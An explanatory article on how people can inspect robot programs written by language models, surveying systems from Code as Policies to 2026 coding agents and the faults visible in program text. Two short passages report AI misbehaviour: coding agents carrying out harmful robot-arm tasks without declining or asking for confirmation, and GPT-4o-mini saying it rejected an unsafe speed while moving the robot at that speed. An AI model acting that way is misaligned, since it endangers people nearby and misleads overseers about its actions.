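# Human inspection of robot code written by language models

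## How does a language model write a robot's program?

A robot usually runs a program that an engineer wrote. The program finds objects through a camera, sends commands to the motors and determines how the robot responds when something changes. Each new task needs new code, which takes time and training to write. Since about 2022, researchers have used large language models, the software behind chatbots, to write this code. These models generate text one small piece at a time and have learned from prose and billions of lines of computer code. A person types or speaks a request, the model writes a short program, and the robot runs it.

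A wrong program can send a heavy arm to the wrong place, so an obvious safeguard is for a person to check the program before it runs. What that person can catch depends on what they have to read, which depends on how the program is produced. The best-known method comes from Google's robotics group. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used OpenAI's Codex, a language model specialised in code, to write Python programs for several real robots. In robotics, a policy is whatever turns what a robot perceives into what it does, and here the policy is a program.

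### A two-line program

One of the requests in the paper is to move rightwards until the robot sees an apple. The model's whole answer is this:

```
while not detect_object("apple"):
    robot.set_velocity(x=0, y=0.1, z=0)
```

The word `while` opens a loop, a stretch of code that the computer repeats as long as some condition holds. The condition here is that `detect_object("apple")` has not returned true. `detect_object` is a function, a named piece of code that another program can run, or "call", by writing its name. This one runs an object detector on the camera image and returns true or false. The word in the brackets is a parameter, a value that the program passes to the function. Changing it to "pear" would make the robot look for a pear instead.

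The second line is the part that repeats. It calls `set_velocity` with three parameters, one for each direction in space. Two of them are zero, and the 0.1 on the y axis moves the robot to the right. So the computer looks for an apple, orders a slow movement to the right, looks again, and leaves the loop once the detector finds an apple. (Whether the robot then halts depends on how `set_velocity` works inside, since no line sets the velocity back to zero.)

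Engineers wrote the code inside the two functions beforehand, and it does not appear in the program. The functions that a generated program may call make up the robot's function library, or API. Some only return information, as `detect_object` does. Others, called primitives, are ready-made robot actions, such as setting a velocity, moving to a point, or grasping a cup.

In one example from the paper, a user follows up an earlier request with "do it again but faster, to the left, and with a banana". The model keeps the loop, changes the name of the fruit, and writes `y=-0.2` where the earlier program had 0.1. The minus sign reverses the direction and the 2 doubles the speed, though the user had not specified how much faster. Liang and colleagues count this as a strength of the method, because the model uses context to turn a vague word into a precise number. But the number is a guess about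 what the user meant, and a person checking the program can't tell from the request alone whether it is right.

### From the request to the moving arm

The model was not trained on this particular robot, so the prompt, the text given to the model, has to introduce the function library. Liang and colleagues build the prompt from hints and examples. The hints are import lines, which name the functions that a Python program will use. The examples are past requests, each followed by correct code.

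One short prompt, for a table with blocks and bowls, has a hint that names two functions. `get_pos` returns the position of an object, and `put_first_on_second` picks one thing up and sets it down on another. Two examples follow. In one, the request is to move a purple bowl to the left, and the code subtracts 0.3 from the bowl's first coordinate. The prompt then lists the objects now on the table and gives the new request, to move the red block a bit to the right.

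The model continues the text with two lines. The first, `target_pos = get_pos('red block') + [0.1, 0]`, looks up where the block is and computes a point slightly to its right. The example used a step of 0.3, but the model chose 0.1 for "a bit". The second line passes the block's name and the new point to `put_first_on_second`. The model was not trained on this task and relies entirely on the prompt. Liang and colleagues therefore insist that the prompt's examples be free of bugs, because a mistake in them leads to unreliable programs later. A reviewer who sees only the finished program does not see the faulty example behind its errors.

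Before running the program, the system checks that it contains no import statements, no names that begin with two underscores, and no calls to `exec` or `eval`, two Python commands that run text as code. The system then uses `exec` to run the program together with the function library. On the real table, with a UR5e robot arm and a suction gripper, the single call to `put_first_on_second` makes the gripper move above the block, descend until it touches something, switch on the suction, move to the target, descend again and release the block.

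These checks protect the computer. They contain no rules about speed, force or position, so a program that drives the arm far too fast would pass them. The procedure also doesn't wait for anyone's approval. The demonstration code on Hugging Face, a site where developers share machine-learning software, prints each generated program on the screen, lets the model fill in any missing functions, and then runs the result immediately unless a developer has switched on a debug setting. By the time someone had read the printout, the program would already be running.

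### Functions that the model fills in later

For longer requests, the model may call functions that do not exist yet, which complicates reading the code. Liang and colleagues encourage this and call it hierarchical code generation. After the model writes a program, the system searches it for undefined functions and sends the model a new query for each one, using a prompt made for writing functions. A new function may also call undefined functions, so the system checks it the same way and repeats the process until every function is defined.

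Liang and colleagues show the result on a request to move blocks to the right for as long as any block with an area above 0.2 lies left of the red bowl. The calls that matter form a tree:

```
main program                           (model)
├─ parse_obj                           (model, own prompt)
│  ├─ get_pos                          (library)
│  └─ get_objs_bigger_than_area_th     (model)
│     └─ get_obj_bbox_area             (model)
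│        └─ get_obj_bbox_xyxy          (library)
└─ put_first_on_second                 (library)
```

The main program reads almost like English. It collects the blocks that fit the description, shifts each of them, and collects again. Code further down determines which blocks fit. At the bottom, `get_obj_bbox_area` multiplies the width of a box around the object by its height. The model had to guess from the name of the library function `get_obj_bbox_xyxy` the order in which it returns the box's corners. It guessed correctly, but if it hadn't, the main program would look the same and the arm would move other blocks. A reader therefore has to follow four pieces of generated text and know what the library functions return.

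On a set of 37 robotics programming problems, the larger Codex model passed the tests on 95 percent with hierarchical generation, compared with 81 percent when it wrote everything in one piece. Short functions with descriptive names are also easier to read one at a time.

`parse_obj` poses another problem for inspection. It is a second language-model program with its own prompt, and the main program passes it a phrase in ordinary English. In the demonstration code, the model writes the Python for that phrase only when the main program calls `parse_obj`, so a person inspecting the code before the run can't see all of it.

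The amount of code to read also depends on the library. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 newer models with primitives of different sizes. A program for lifting a red cube is short when it uses large primitives, which engineers had tailored to the tasks. With small primitives, such as a function that only computes joint angles for a given hand position, the model has to write much more code to do what a single large primitive did. Success rates fell as the primitives became smaller. Smaller primitives let a reader check more of the robot's behaviour in the program itself instead of trusting the library, but the code is longer and harder to follow. Engineers no longer necessarily write the whole library. Fu and colleagues gathered the functions from successful runs of all 12 models and had Gemini 3 Pro pick out the recurring ones. Later programs used the resulting nine functions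 as a library.

### The slow writer and the fast controller

A language model responds too slowly to steer a motor. Videos on the *Code as Policies* project website show long pauses between command and response, which the researchers attribute mostly to waiting for OpenAI's servers. The model therefore writes the program in a slow layer, while a controller, the software that turns a target into motor commands, carries out and continually corrects each motion in a fast layer.

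The generated program for Google's mobile kitchen robot passes a position to a library function, `goto_pos`, and the robot's internal motion planner works out the route. Fu and colleagues divide their system in the same way. A single call in the program can take the controller through many small updates, and planning software below the program deals with collisions and with points that the arm cannot reach. Someone who reads the program therefore learns the destination but not the path.

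Liang and colleagues also had the model write simple controllers, one to balance a pole on a cart and one to move a simulated arm by setting the turning forces at its joints. The arm controller did not account for gravity. Someone checking such a program has to judge the control mathematics as well as the list of places the robot is told to go.

Newer systems also change how often the model writes code. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) points out that in the original method, the finished code decides what the robot does next. Some later variants write new code after each run. Fu and colleagues gave the model the outcome of one program before it wrote the next, which raised success rates for most models. Anyone who wants to inspect all the code must then read a new program every round. The system in *Make Code as Policy Great Again* returns control to the model after each tool runs,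 so there is no complete program to read in advance.

### Who checks, and when

Inspection is a check before the robot moves. The person may check the code itself or a substitute, such as a summary in ordinary words or a simulated run. In supervision, somebody watches the robot while it moves and can stop it. The manual checking that Liang and Zeng (2022) mention in *Robots That Write Their Own Code* as a guard against unintended behaviour is a check of the generated program.

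An inspector reading the program and a supervisor watching the robot can see different things. A wrong coordinate is in the text before the robot moves, so an inspector can in principle find it without risk. If a detector mistakes a tomato for an apple, the program shows no sign of the error, and Liang and colleagues attribute many of their failures on real robots to inaccurate detection. A supervisor can see such an error, but only once the robot has begun to act on it, and must then react in time. Some systems combine the two checks. In the system Fu and colleagues built, a person can give corrections between rounds, which lead to a new program that can be inspected.

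Who does the checking also matters. The robot programmer reads Python, knows the function library and can tell what a velocity of 0.2 means on this machine, but skilled people rarely rely on reading alone. In *CaP-X*, seven of the researchers, each with at least two years of experience in programming robots, wrote the same programs as the models by hand for comparison. They ran and corrected their code until it was good, but the finished versions succeeded in only 88.5 percent of attempts on average.

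End users want the robot to do something but are not professional programmers or roboticists. They stand to gain the most from language models. In Last Week in AI's *Robots That Write Their Own Code*, Liang describes plain language as an interface that non-experts can use, and in the Google demonstrations people gave spoken commands and heard spoken replies. End users know better than anyone what they meant by "a bit to the right", but most of them cannot read the line of code in which the model interpreted the phrase.

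The third reviewer is the operator, who runs the robot as part of their daily work. ISO's robotics vocabulary standard lists operator and programmer as separate terms. The OPC Foundation, an industrial standards body, cites ISO's definition of an operator as the person designated to "start, monitor, and stop" the robot's intended operation. These tasks are mostly supervision and don't include reading a program. An operator may know the machine and its workspace very well, but often has to divide their attention between a newly generated program and other duties.

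## What did Google and Microsoft ask the human reader to do?

Neither Google nor Microsoft settled whether a programmer, an end user or an operator should check a generated program. Google's researchers mentioned a manual check once, in brackets. Microsoft's researchers made a user's judgement one of the four steps in their procedure, and accepted that this user might have no technical training.

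### Google's text filter and a remark in brackets

Liang and colleagues call their generated policies interpretable because they consist of code, and they say the benefit is that people can easily modify and reuse them. They don't propose that someone read each program before it runs. The only check is the text filter that software applies before the run.

They describe this as checking that a program is safe to run, but the rules protect only the computer, by restricting the program to the functions that engineers gave it. An import statement could load Python's tools for deleting files or opening network connections. Names with double underscores can give a program access to Python's internals, and through them to functions outside its library. `exec` and `eval` can run text that the program puts together while it is running, which a filter can't search beforehand.

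Liang and colleagues admit that they cannot tell in advance whether a response will be correct. They also assume that every request is feasible. Their simulated tests give a rough idea of how often a reader would have had an error to find. They tested 14 kinds of tabletop task, with 50 attempts at each. The programs succeeded in 94.3 percent of attempts when the instructions and objects resembled those in the prompt. With new instructions and new objects, the success rate fell to 71 percent overall and 38 percent for placing a block a given distance to one side of a bowl. A scripted detector supplied the positions of the objects, so the camera errors that affected the real robots probably explain few of these failures.

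Programmers usually catch some of their mistakes with unit tests, short programs that run a piece of code and compare its output with the right answer. Liang and colleagues point out that a robot has to carry out a new request without anyone writing such tests first. They also tried having a language model repair faulty code, but dropped the idea because the model sometimes left the mistake in place and sometimes changed what the function did. The only text they ask a person to read is the prompt. If the model writes incorrect code, the engineer should first look for bugs in the prompt's examples.

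In the blog post of 2 November 2022, Liang and Zeng warn that generated programs may cause unintended behaviour in physical hardware "unless manually checked per runtime". The phrase most naturally means a check before each run, though they don't spell this out. They also don't say who should do the check or what that person should look for.

Liang and Zeng themselves propose a different safeguard, built-in checks that limit which primitives the system can use. An engineer might leave out any function that sets the force of a joint, for example, or make the velocity function reject high values. They concede that new combinations of known primitives need more work before anyone can call them equally safe. Suppose a library lets the arm carry a cup, move to any point above the table and open its gripper. Each action is harmless in the right place, but a program could use all three to drop a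 full cup on someone's hand. Limits on single actions would not prevent this, so a person or some other check still has to judge the order of the actions and where each one happens.

### Microsoft's four steps

Three months later, Microsoft's researchers gave the person a fixed place in the procedure. Vemprala, Bonatti and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT for Robotics*, set out four steps:

1. The developers define a library of high-level robot functions with descriptive names.
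2. They write a prompt that describes the objective and lists the functions that ChatGPT may use. It can also contain constraints.
3. The user evaluates the code, either by analysing it directly or by running it in simulation, and gives ChatGPT feedback on its quality and safety.
4. After some rounds of this, the final code can go onto the robot.

Microsoft's "ChatGPT for Robotics" describes the user as "on the loop", in contrast to the engineer "in the loop" who writes and corrects a conventional robot's code. The paper uses "on the loop" for two jobs. In the third step, the user judges a program before the robot runs it, which is inspection. Elsewhere, the user monitors ChatGPT's unexpected behaviours and intervenes, which is closer to supervision.

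Vemprala and colleagues are firmer than Google about the need for human review. They argue that language models will eventually produce incorrect responses, so a human should make sure that the code is good and safe before it runs on the robot. They add that such tools should not have full control of a robot system, especially where safety is critical. Microsoft's accompanying web page, *ChatGPT for Robotics*, says that ChatGPT's outputs are "not meant to be deployed directly on robots without careful analysis" and encourages people to try the programs in simulation first.

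The same page also contains the closest thing to a rule for when the user can stop checking, which is that the code can go onto the robot "when the user is happy with the solution". This criterion depends entirely on who the user is, since someone who misses a fault will be just as happy as someone who has established that there is none.

### Can a non-technical user do it?

Vemprala and colleagues call the user "potentially non-technical", as does the web page. A person who cannot read Python cannot analyze the code directly, so in practice the third step leaves them with only the simulator and ChatGPT's explanations of its own code.

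The users in the paper's examples know much more than that. In one example, which the researchers present as a test of the non-technical user, a simulated drone inspects a wind turbine. The user tells it to keep 12 metres away along the X axis, and later to fly at an angle of -30 degrees in the YZ plane. Someone who gives these instructions already understands the robot's coordinate system.

In a second drone example, the user wants a drone to approach a goal in small steps, using a sensor that measures the distance to whatever is straight ahead. The drone may fly only if it has at least 10 metres of free space in front of it, and otherwise has to turn until it does. ChatGPT writes a program, and the user corrects it twice. The first correction is that the drone needs to face the goal again after each step, which anyone watching a simulated flight could have noticed. To make the second, the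 user had to have read the code and know the library. The user points out that the program ignores the drone's current yaw angle (the direction it is pointing) when it computes the next step, and that the library has a function `get_yaw()` for this.

The corrected program still contains a serious error. It computes the step with expressions such as `math.cos(current_yaw)`, but the prompt says that `get_yaw()` returns degrees, and Python's `cos` function expects radians. If the drone faces 30 degrees, `cos` treats the number as 30 radians, which is the same direction as about 279 degrees. The drone would then fly five metres in a direction more than 110 degrees from the one it faces, where its sensor has measured nothing. The printed conversation ends with this version and doesn't mention the units. So a user who knew the library well enough to name a missing function either overlooked the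 error or dealt with it in a later exchange that the paper leaves out.

This is one program, which the researchers chose to show how well ChatGPT takes feedback, and neither company's papers test the reader. Liang and colleagues measured whether programs passed tests and completed tasks. Vemprala and colleagues printed conversations but did not report how many programs users accepted or rejected, or how many faulty ones they let through. The two papers and two web pages contain no checklist for the reader and no criterion that a program must meet. Vemprala and colleagues leave proper methods for testing and verification to later research.

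### *RobotGPT* and the success test

*RobotGPT* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Samsung and two universities, soon gave the person something else to read. It uses ChatGPT in three roles. The first is to write the program for a task such as stacking blocks. The second is to write a success test, a function called `is_task_success` that determines from the simulated scene whether the task is complete. A simulator runs the program and then the test. If the test fails, ChatGPT's third role is to work out a likely reason from the program and the objects' final positions, then write a new version of the program. It can do this up to three times.

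The person double-checks the success test and corrects it if it is wrong. Jin and colleagues chose this arrangement to limit people's work, and for simple tasks it probably does. The prompt for the stacking test provides a single function, `checkOnTop`, which checks whether one object is on top of another. A test for two cubes needs little more than one call to it. The person has to judge whether that call checks the right condition, which is much easier than following the coordinates in the program.

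The success test leaves out a lot, though. In one common failure, the program dropped bottles onto a tray when the task was to arrange them neatly. It would have passed a test that checked only whether every bottle was on the tray. A test of final positions also can't show how fast the arm moved or what it nearly hit.

As a second protection against that, Jin and colleagues never run the generated program on the real robot. Programs that pass the test produce demonstrations in the simulator, which the researchers use to train a neural network that controls the arm. Over eight simulated tasks, the network succeeded in 91.5 percent of attempts on average, compared with 38.5 percent for ChatGPT's programs. On the real arm it succeeded in 43 of 60 attempts, and the researchers attributed most of the failures to imprecise placing. However, nobody can read a trained network line by line, so the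 person who approved the test has no program to inspect.

Jin and colleagues do not report how many success tests were wrong or how many of those a person caught, so it is unknown how well the double-checking worked. They tested people only on writing programs. Ten participants with experience in robotics or image processing had 70 minutes to program ten tasks, and only five finished.

### Agents that write, run and rewrite

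The procedures of 2022 and 2023 produce one finished program per request. Many systems from 2026 instead use a coding agent, a language model that can write files, run programs and revise them based on the results. *RAPID* (2026) explains the change by noting that human engineers also develop a robot program by running it, looking at what failed and revising it. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) lists several systems that give a general-purpose coding agent access to the robot's programming interface, with few extra tools for the task.

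One request can now produce a series of programs, depending on how many attempts the agent needs. In the multi-turn version of *CaP-X*, where the model writes one program per turn, Fu and colleagues do not reset the scene between turns. In *EmbodiedEvo* (2026), the agent keeps editing and resubmitting the same file within one session. Changing the code does not undo what the robot has already done, so each new version starts from the scene the last one left.

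Reading the code is harder when the robot runs several versions of a program in turn, because earlier versions may have changed the scene. Neither Google nor Microsoft had to consider this. A line that lowers the gripper may be fine in the first program and wrong in the fourth, because the robot knocked over a cup while running the third. To approve every version, a person would have to check the table as well as the code each time, while the robot waited.

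Some systems end with a fixed program. In *RESET* (2026), the agent practises in a virtual copy of the workspace. When its first program for one task left an apple beside the bowl, the agent replaced a single arm movement with a loop that tries lower and lower heights. The final programs then ran unchanged on real robots without human intervention. A person could in principle read such a program before it runs on the hardware. In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), the agent revises its programs on the real robot, so earlier drafts move the arm before a final version exists. Each of the eight final programs ran 30 times without involving a human or a coding agent.

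### Where the person went

In several of these systems, people do their work before the agent writes its first program. In *ENPIRE* (2026), people assess the environment in which the agent will practise, including its safety constraints, automatic reset and automatic check for success. The paper treats this as a one-time effort. In *RAPID*, a person demonstrates the task once, and the system derives the success criteria and the primitives from the recording. In *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026), people write procedures in ordinary language, with measured values, verification steps and known pitfalls, including checks that had wrongly reported success. The agent also has to save its code in script files, so people can read it afterwards.

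*Make Code as Policy Great Again* comes closest to giving a human reader code that stays fixed. A programming agent writes a set of tools, each a complete motion such as picking an object up and placing it elsewhere. Each tool must pass validation before it joins the set, which the researchers then freeze. For five simulated tasks there were 13 reusable tools and one made specially for pouring balls, few enough for a person to read them all. But a second agent decides during the run which tool to use and with which parameters, up to a limit of 100 commands, and someone who had read every tool beforehand would not have seen those decisions. The results suggest that bad decisions by this agent caused many of the failures. A human operator who used the same tools through a graphical interface succeeded in 23 of 25 attempts, while the best agent succeeded in 15.

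Automatic limits provide some of the protection that Google wanted from its bounded primitives. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), an agent rewrites a simulated robot's controller between attempts. The system caps the size of every movement and returns to the last working version if the new code doesn't compile. These limits apply even to programs that nobody reads, but like Google's, they restrict only one action at a time.

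Two of the 2026 systems keep a person closer to the decision. In *RoboCritics* (2026), a language model writes the program, and automatic checkers examine the resulting motion and propose changes. The user reviews these changes and runs the new program in simulation to see whether it does what they wanted before it goes to the robot. This process adds automatic checkers to Microsoft's third step.

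The other system writes programs for ABB industrial arms and corrects them using ABB's simulator, RobotStudio. *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports that the system still needs expert supervision. Some programs looked plausible as text but failed in the simulator because the arm could not reach a target or moved unsafely while recovering from an error. Microsoft had offered direct analysis and simulation as alternatives, but direct analysis can miss faults like these that simulation reveals.

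The word "inspectable" has also come to refer to inspection by software. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls code inspectable, meaning that the software around the model can read its traces, store them and act on them. The paper lists human oversight of safety-critical actions among the open problems.

An agent could also bring a person back into the process by asking for confirmation before it acts. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, gave current coding agents control of a robot arm and assigned them tasks that would cause harm. No model declined a task or asked for confirmation first. Developers who want a person to approve a program before it runs will therefore have to build that step into the system themselves.

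## Which faults can be seen in the program text?

Someone approving a generated program can miss many faults because they leave little trace in the code. Suppose a program contains the line `move_to(0.4, 0.2, 0.05)`, which sends the gripper to a point. If the lines above it compute a different target that the program never uses, a careful reader can tell from the text alone that something is wrong. If `move_to` expects millimetres, the reader has to consult the library's documentation to find out. If a mug stands between the gripper and the point, the reader has to know the scene and the arm's path to notice the problem.

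It helps to call these text faults, library faults and scene faults. All three occur in function calls, parameters and loops:

| | Text fault | Library fault | Scene fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | The gripper lets go of a cup that a later line is supposed to put down | The program gives an object's name to a function that needs coordinates | The object is out of the arm's reach |
| Parameter | The comment gives one distance and the code another | The program passes degrees to a function that expects radians | The speed is too high with a person so close |
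| Loop | Nothing ends the loop if the object never appears | The loop waits for a condition that the function cannot report yet | The loop keeps trying to move a block that is stuck |

The boundaries depend on the reader. A programmer who has used a library for years may spot a library fault without looking anything up.

### Calls: an omelette with the stove left on

Vemprala and colleagues print a program in which a household robot makes an omelette. It illustrates a well-written prompt and is not deployed code. The library has four functions. `locate_object` returns an object's coordinates, `go_to_location` moves the robot, `pick_up` takes hold of something, and `use_item` performs "an appropriate action" with it. The program looks up the positions of five objects and then goes through these steps, shown here in shortened form:

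```
go to fridge    pick up eggs
go to bowl      use eggs       (crack them into the bowl)
go to pan       pick up pan
                use pan        (put it on the stove)
go to "oil"     pick up oil
go to pan       use oil        (pour it into the pan)
go to "bowl"    pick up bowl
go to pan       use bowl       (pour the eggs into the pan)
go to stove     use stove      (switch it on)
```

The most dangerous fault is that the program ends with the stove on. The robot switches it on as its last action, and the program then prints a message and stops. No line waits for the eggs to cook or turns the stove off. A reader who knows hardly any Python can find this fault in the text by asking what state the kitchen is in when the program ends.

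The quotation marks in the list show another fault. Six of the eight calls to `go_to_location` pass coordinates, but two pass an object's name. The program also looks up the oil's coordinates but never uses them. A reader can see that the calls are inconsistent without documentation, but has to know what the function accepts to decide which kind of call is wrong. The description in the prompt is ambiguous, because the parameter is called `object_name` but the function is described as moving the robot to XYZ coordinates. Python doesn't check the arguments before the program starts, so if the function accepts only coordinates, the program would fail at the oil, after the robot has cracked the eggs and picked up the pan.

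A less obvious problem is that the program looks up the pan's position only once, at the start. According to a comment, the robot then puts the pan on the stove, but it later returns to the old position to pour in the oil and the eggs. This does no harm if the pan was on the stove all along, but if it was on a shelf, the robot would pour raw egg onto the shelf. A reader who doesn't know the kitchen can't tell which would happen. The library also has no function for putting things down, so only the code inside `use_item` could show whether the robot lets go of the oil before it picks up the bowl.

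Clear function names don't always make a dangerous call easy to recognise. In *Do Ambiguous Prompts Lead to Risky Behavior?*, Andrao, Morra and Schiavo (2026) had GPT-4o turn 56 home automation rules worded by people with intellectual disabilities into pseudo-code, an informal outline of a program. Two researchers found errors in 19 of the 56 outlines, and six contained actions that could put people in danger. Five of those six responded to fire or smoke by opening all doors and windows. A call named `openWindow` is easy to understand, but the reader also has to know that opening windows can help a fire spread.

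### Parameters: numbers that depend on something else

Some wrong parameters contradict the surrounding text. Fu and colleagues print a block-stacking program by Gemini 3 Pro in which a comment gives the safety gap as 1 cm, but the next line adds 1.5 cm. A reader can find this small discrepancy from the program text alone. In another program, the same model sets the gripper's downward orientation with four numbers and includes a comment that these are "often" right for this arm. Such a comment shows the reader which values are guesses.

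More often, the reader needs to know the library's conventions. In the apple loop, a positive y value moves the robot to the right, but in the tabletop prompt from the same paper, Liang and colleagues move a block to the right by adding to its first coordinate, x. A reader who knows only one of these conventions could misread a direction in the other program. Similarly, a reader needs to know that Python's `cos` function expects radians to see the fault in the drone program that passed it degrees. The order of commands can also matter. In an example from *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the robot sets off before its mapping software is ready and later moves backwards by a negative distance.

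A formula can hide the same kind of mistake. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite*, the code that converted a point in the camera image to a position in space had the wrong sign for the y coordinate. The sign is visible in the text, but readers must know how the camera's axes are arranged to see that it is wrong. The agent found the error only with feedback from failed attempts.

Whether a parameter is right can depend on the situation. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tests language models that control a humanoid robot through single commands instead of complete programs. In one exchange, the user asks for 50 percent speed, which the safety rules forbid at the measured distance of 0.6 metres. GPT-4o-mini reads the sensors, writes that it rejects the request, and moves the robot forward at 50 percent anyway. Someone who read only the reply would think that the robot had not moved, and even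 someone who read the command would need the distance to know that the speed was too high. The critics in *RoboCritics* avoid this problem by judging speed and collisions from the execution trace.

### Loops: what if there is no apple?

The apple loop from *Code as Policies* is also an illustration, not deployed code. If there is no apple, or the detector doesn't recognise it, nothing in the program stops the robot from moving right. This is a text fault. The loop has only one exit, and a cautious programmer would add another, such as a ten-second time limit.

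Readers can't answer other questions about these two lines from the text alone. The program doesn't give the unit of the velocity. If the unit is metres per second, the robot travels six metres in a minute at 0.1. If the detector also needs half a second for each image, the robot travels another five centimetres before the program can react to the apple. After the loop ends, some controllers would stop the robot because no new command arrives, while others would keep the last velocity and the robot would continue past the apple.

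In another example from the same paper, the robot has to move a Coke can a bit to the right. A loop moves the gripper to the can while `obj_in_gripper` returns false, and the program closes the gripper only after the loop ends. This works if the function returns true as soon as the can is between the open fingers. But the function's name could also mean that it returns true only when the gripper is holding the can, in which case the loop never ends, because the command to close the gripper comes after it.

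A correctly written loop can also run forever because of what happens in the scene. One of the paper's tabletop programs moves a red block five centimetres at a time until it is no longer to the left of a blue bowl. If the gripper keeps missing the block, the block stays where it is and the loop never ends. The reader can see that the program doesn't limit the number of attempts, but can't tell from the text how likely a miss is.

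### The errors that Chen and Huang counted in 2023

In *Forgetful Large Language Models*, Chen and Huang (2023) made an early count of the faults in generated robot programs. They gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), Google's Bard and Meta's LLaMA-2 the same laboratory task ten times each. A robot arm had to pick up a 25 ml graduated cylinder, pour its contents into a 500 ml beaker and put the cylinder back. None of the 30 programs completed the task. All three models are long out of date, but the types of error are still useful for thinking about inspection.

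Chen and Huang distinguish interpretation errors, which prevent the code from running properly, from execution errors, which let the code run but make the task fail. The interpretation errors were undefined names, incorrect syntax, missing imports, and mistakes in setting up ROS, a widely used robot software system. Execution errors are either factual, such as an invented measurement, or physical, such as an unnecessary movement that ruins the task.

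They then revised the prompt and repeated the experiment. The results for the three models add up as follows:

| Programs, out of 30 | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| With a factual error | 29 | 2 |
| With a physical error | 28 | 3 |
| With an interpretation error | 5 | 12 |
| Completed the task | 0 | 18 |

(The paper's text gives Bard a success rate of 70 percent with the revised prompt, but the table of trials lists eight successes out of ten. The total of 18 follows the table.)

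In one factual error, a program gave the cylinder a height of 6.5 cm instead of the 15.5 cm stated in the prompt. Programs for this robot pass such measurements to a virtual workspace that the motion planner uses. With the wrong height, the planner would treat the top nine centimetres of the cylinder as empty space. The same program gave the 500 ml beaker a radius of 6.5 cm, which is the radius of the one-litre beaker. The worked example in the prompt mistakenly labels the one-litre beaker as 500 ml, so the model may have copied a human error.

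Some execution errors seem visible in the program text, although Chen and Huang write that they surface only when someone observes the undesirable result. A reader who also has the prompt could compare the two heights. In their example of a physical error, the robot pours, then lowers the cylinder towards the beaker and opens its gripper before going to put the cylinder back. A reader who tracks what the gripper is holding could see that it returns empty. However, Chen and Huang didn't ask anyone to inspect the programs, so their results don't show how many people would notice.

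The revised prompt gave the model a new library function that returned the objects' measurements, so the model no longer had to copy them from the prompt. It also added instructions to the request, including one not to move above the beaker before pouring. That instruction addressed a mistake the researchers had already seen, and they tested it on the same task, so the improvement may not carry over to other tasks. Telling the models to treat all the information in the prompt as fact had not solved the problem.

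All 12 programs that still failed contained at least one interpretation error. This makes inspection easier, because software catches most such errors and reports where they are. With the original prompt, 25 of the 30 programs had only execution errors, which a person would have had to find by reading the code or watching the robot.

### How often do current programs fail?

Recent failure rates vary widely with the model, the task and the amount of testing before the final run. Nie and colleagues ran generated programs on a real household robot using the method from *Code as Policies*, without any further checks. The programs completed between 20 and 40 percent of 15 tasks. GPT-4o, an old model by 2026 standards, did best, and the much smaller Qwen-8B did worst. *CaP-X* covered newer models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but none matched the human experts' programs when given small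 primitives and only one attempt at writing the program.

Much higher success rates are possible when an agent can practise. In *MARGIN*, Duan, Du and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write programs for 80 simulated tasks, test them on 15 practice scenes per task and repair them. The programs then succeeded in 98.2 percent of 4,000 attempts in new scenes. The agent from *CaP-X* had averaged 18.2 percent on six categories of the same benchmark. The newer model may not explain the whole difference, because the two systems also used different tools and procedures.

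Of the 73 failures that remained, 53 came from programs that had succeeded in all 15 practice scenes. Duan and colleagues found that programs that had come close to the time limit in practice failed in 4 percent of new attempts, compared with 1.35 percent for the others. A reader would have trouble estimating from the code how long the robot will take, since that depends on how often it has to retry a grasp or take a detour.

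Two results from neighbouring kinds of robot programming differ just as widely. In *Auto-HSI* (2026), language models wrote programs for robot swarms, and 91.4 percent of 270 trials produced simulated movements that looked enough like the intended ones. *ROSTrans* (2026) had six models convert existing robot software from ROS 1 to its successor, ROS 2. On their first attempt, they solved between 5.7 and 10.9 percent of 108 tasks. This kind of software is usually more complicated than a program for moving a block, so the figures are weak evidence about short task programs. They do show that good results on one kind of robot code don't carry over to all the others.

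These studies measure whether the program worked, but a robot can complete its task while moving dangerously fast. Counts of broken safety limits are much rarer. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke none of the rules in five runs with the full conversation available, while the small model qwen3:8b broke them 156 times in five runs. Cloud models broke the rules 61 times, and only three of these violations involved a misleadingly safe distance reading. These figures come from single commands by small or older models, and comparable counts for complete programs by the latest models seem to be missing.

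Researchers rarely count errors the same way from one generation of models to the next, so it is also hard to say exactly which errors have become rarer. Errors that stop the code from running still occur. *Efficient Skill Grounding via Code Refactoring with Small Language Models* (2026) lists undefined variables, an unclosed bracket and a parameter that the function doesn't accept. Fu and colleagues also had trouble with open-source models whose code did not compile, and adding usage examples to the documentation helped.

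For the strongest agents, such errors are probably now a small part of the problem. Most of the failures in *MARGIN* came from programs that had already run 15 times without a failure, so a missing import or a misspelt function could hardly be the cause. Some systems also remove these errors automatically. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026), code has to pass checks of its syntax and function calls before a language model reviews it for other weaknesses. The faults left for a human reader are mostly in the library or the scene. Fu and colleagues give an example in which the program text is correct and specifies the can of alphabet soup, but the vision model often selects the tomato sauce.

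### Why is a missing line harder to notice?

Fu and colleagues also print a program by a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, that is supposed to put a red cube on a green one. It finds both cubes, calculates a point five centimetres above the green one, moves the gripper there and opens it. According to a comment, this releases the red cube, but the robot never picked it up. Each line makes sense by itself, and the comments describe a reasonable plan.

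A reader can check a wrong line by looking up the function or comparing the number with the request, but to notice a missing line they have to rely on what they know about the task, and then work out whether the omission matters. The omelette program has no line that opens the fridge, but `pick_up` might do that. It also has no line that turns off the stove, and nothing in the library's description suggests that another function would. A reader who objected to every step the program leaves out would raise many false alarms.

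This reasoning rests on examples, and no published experiment seems to have compared how often people overlook missing lines and wrong lines in robot programs. Some omissions are also easy to find. Python stops with an error message if an import is missing, but it doesn't report a missing command to turn off a stove, because no rule of the language requires one.

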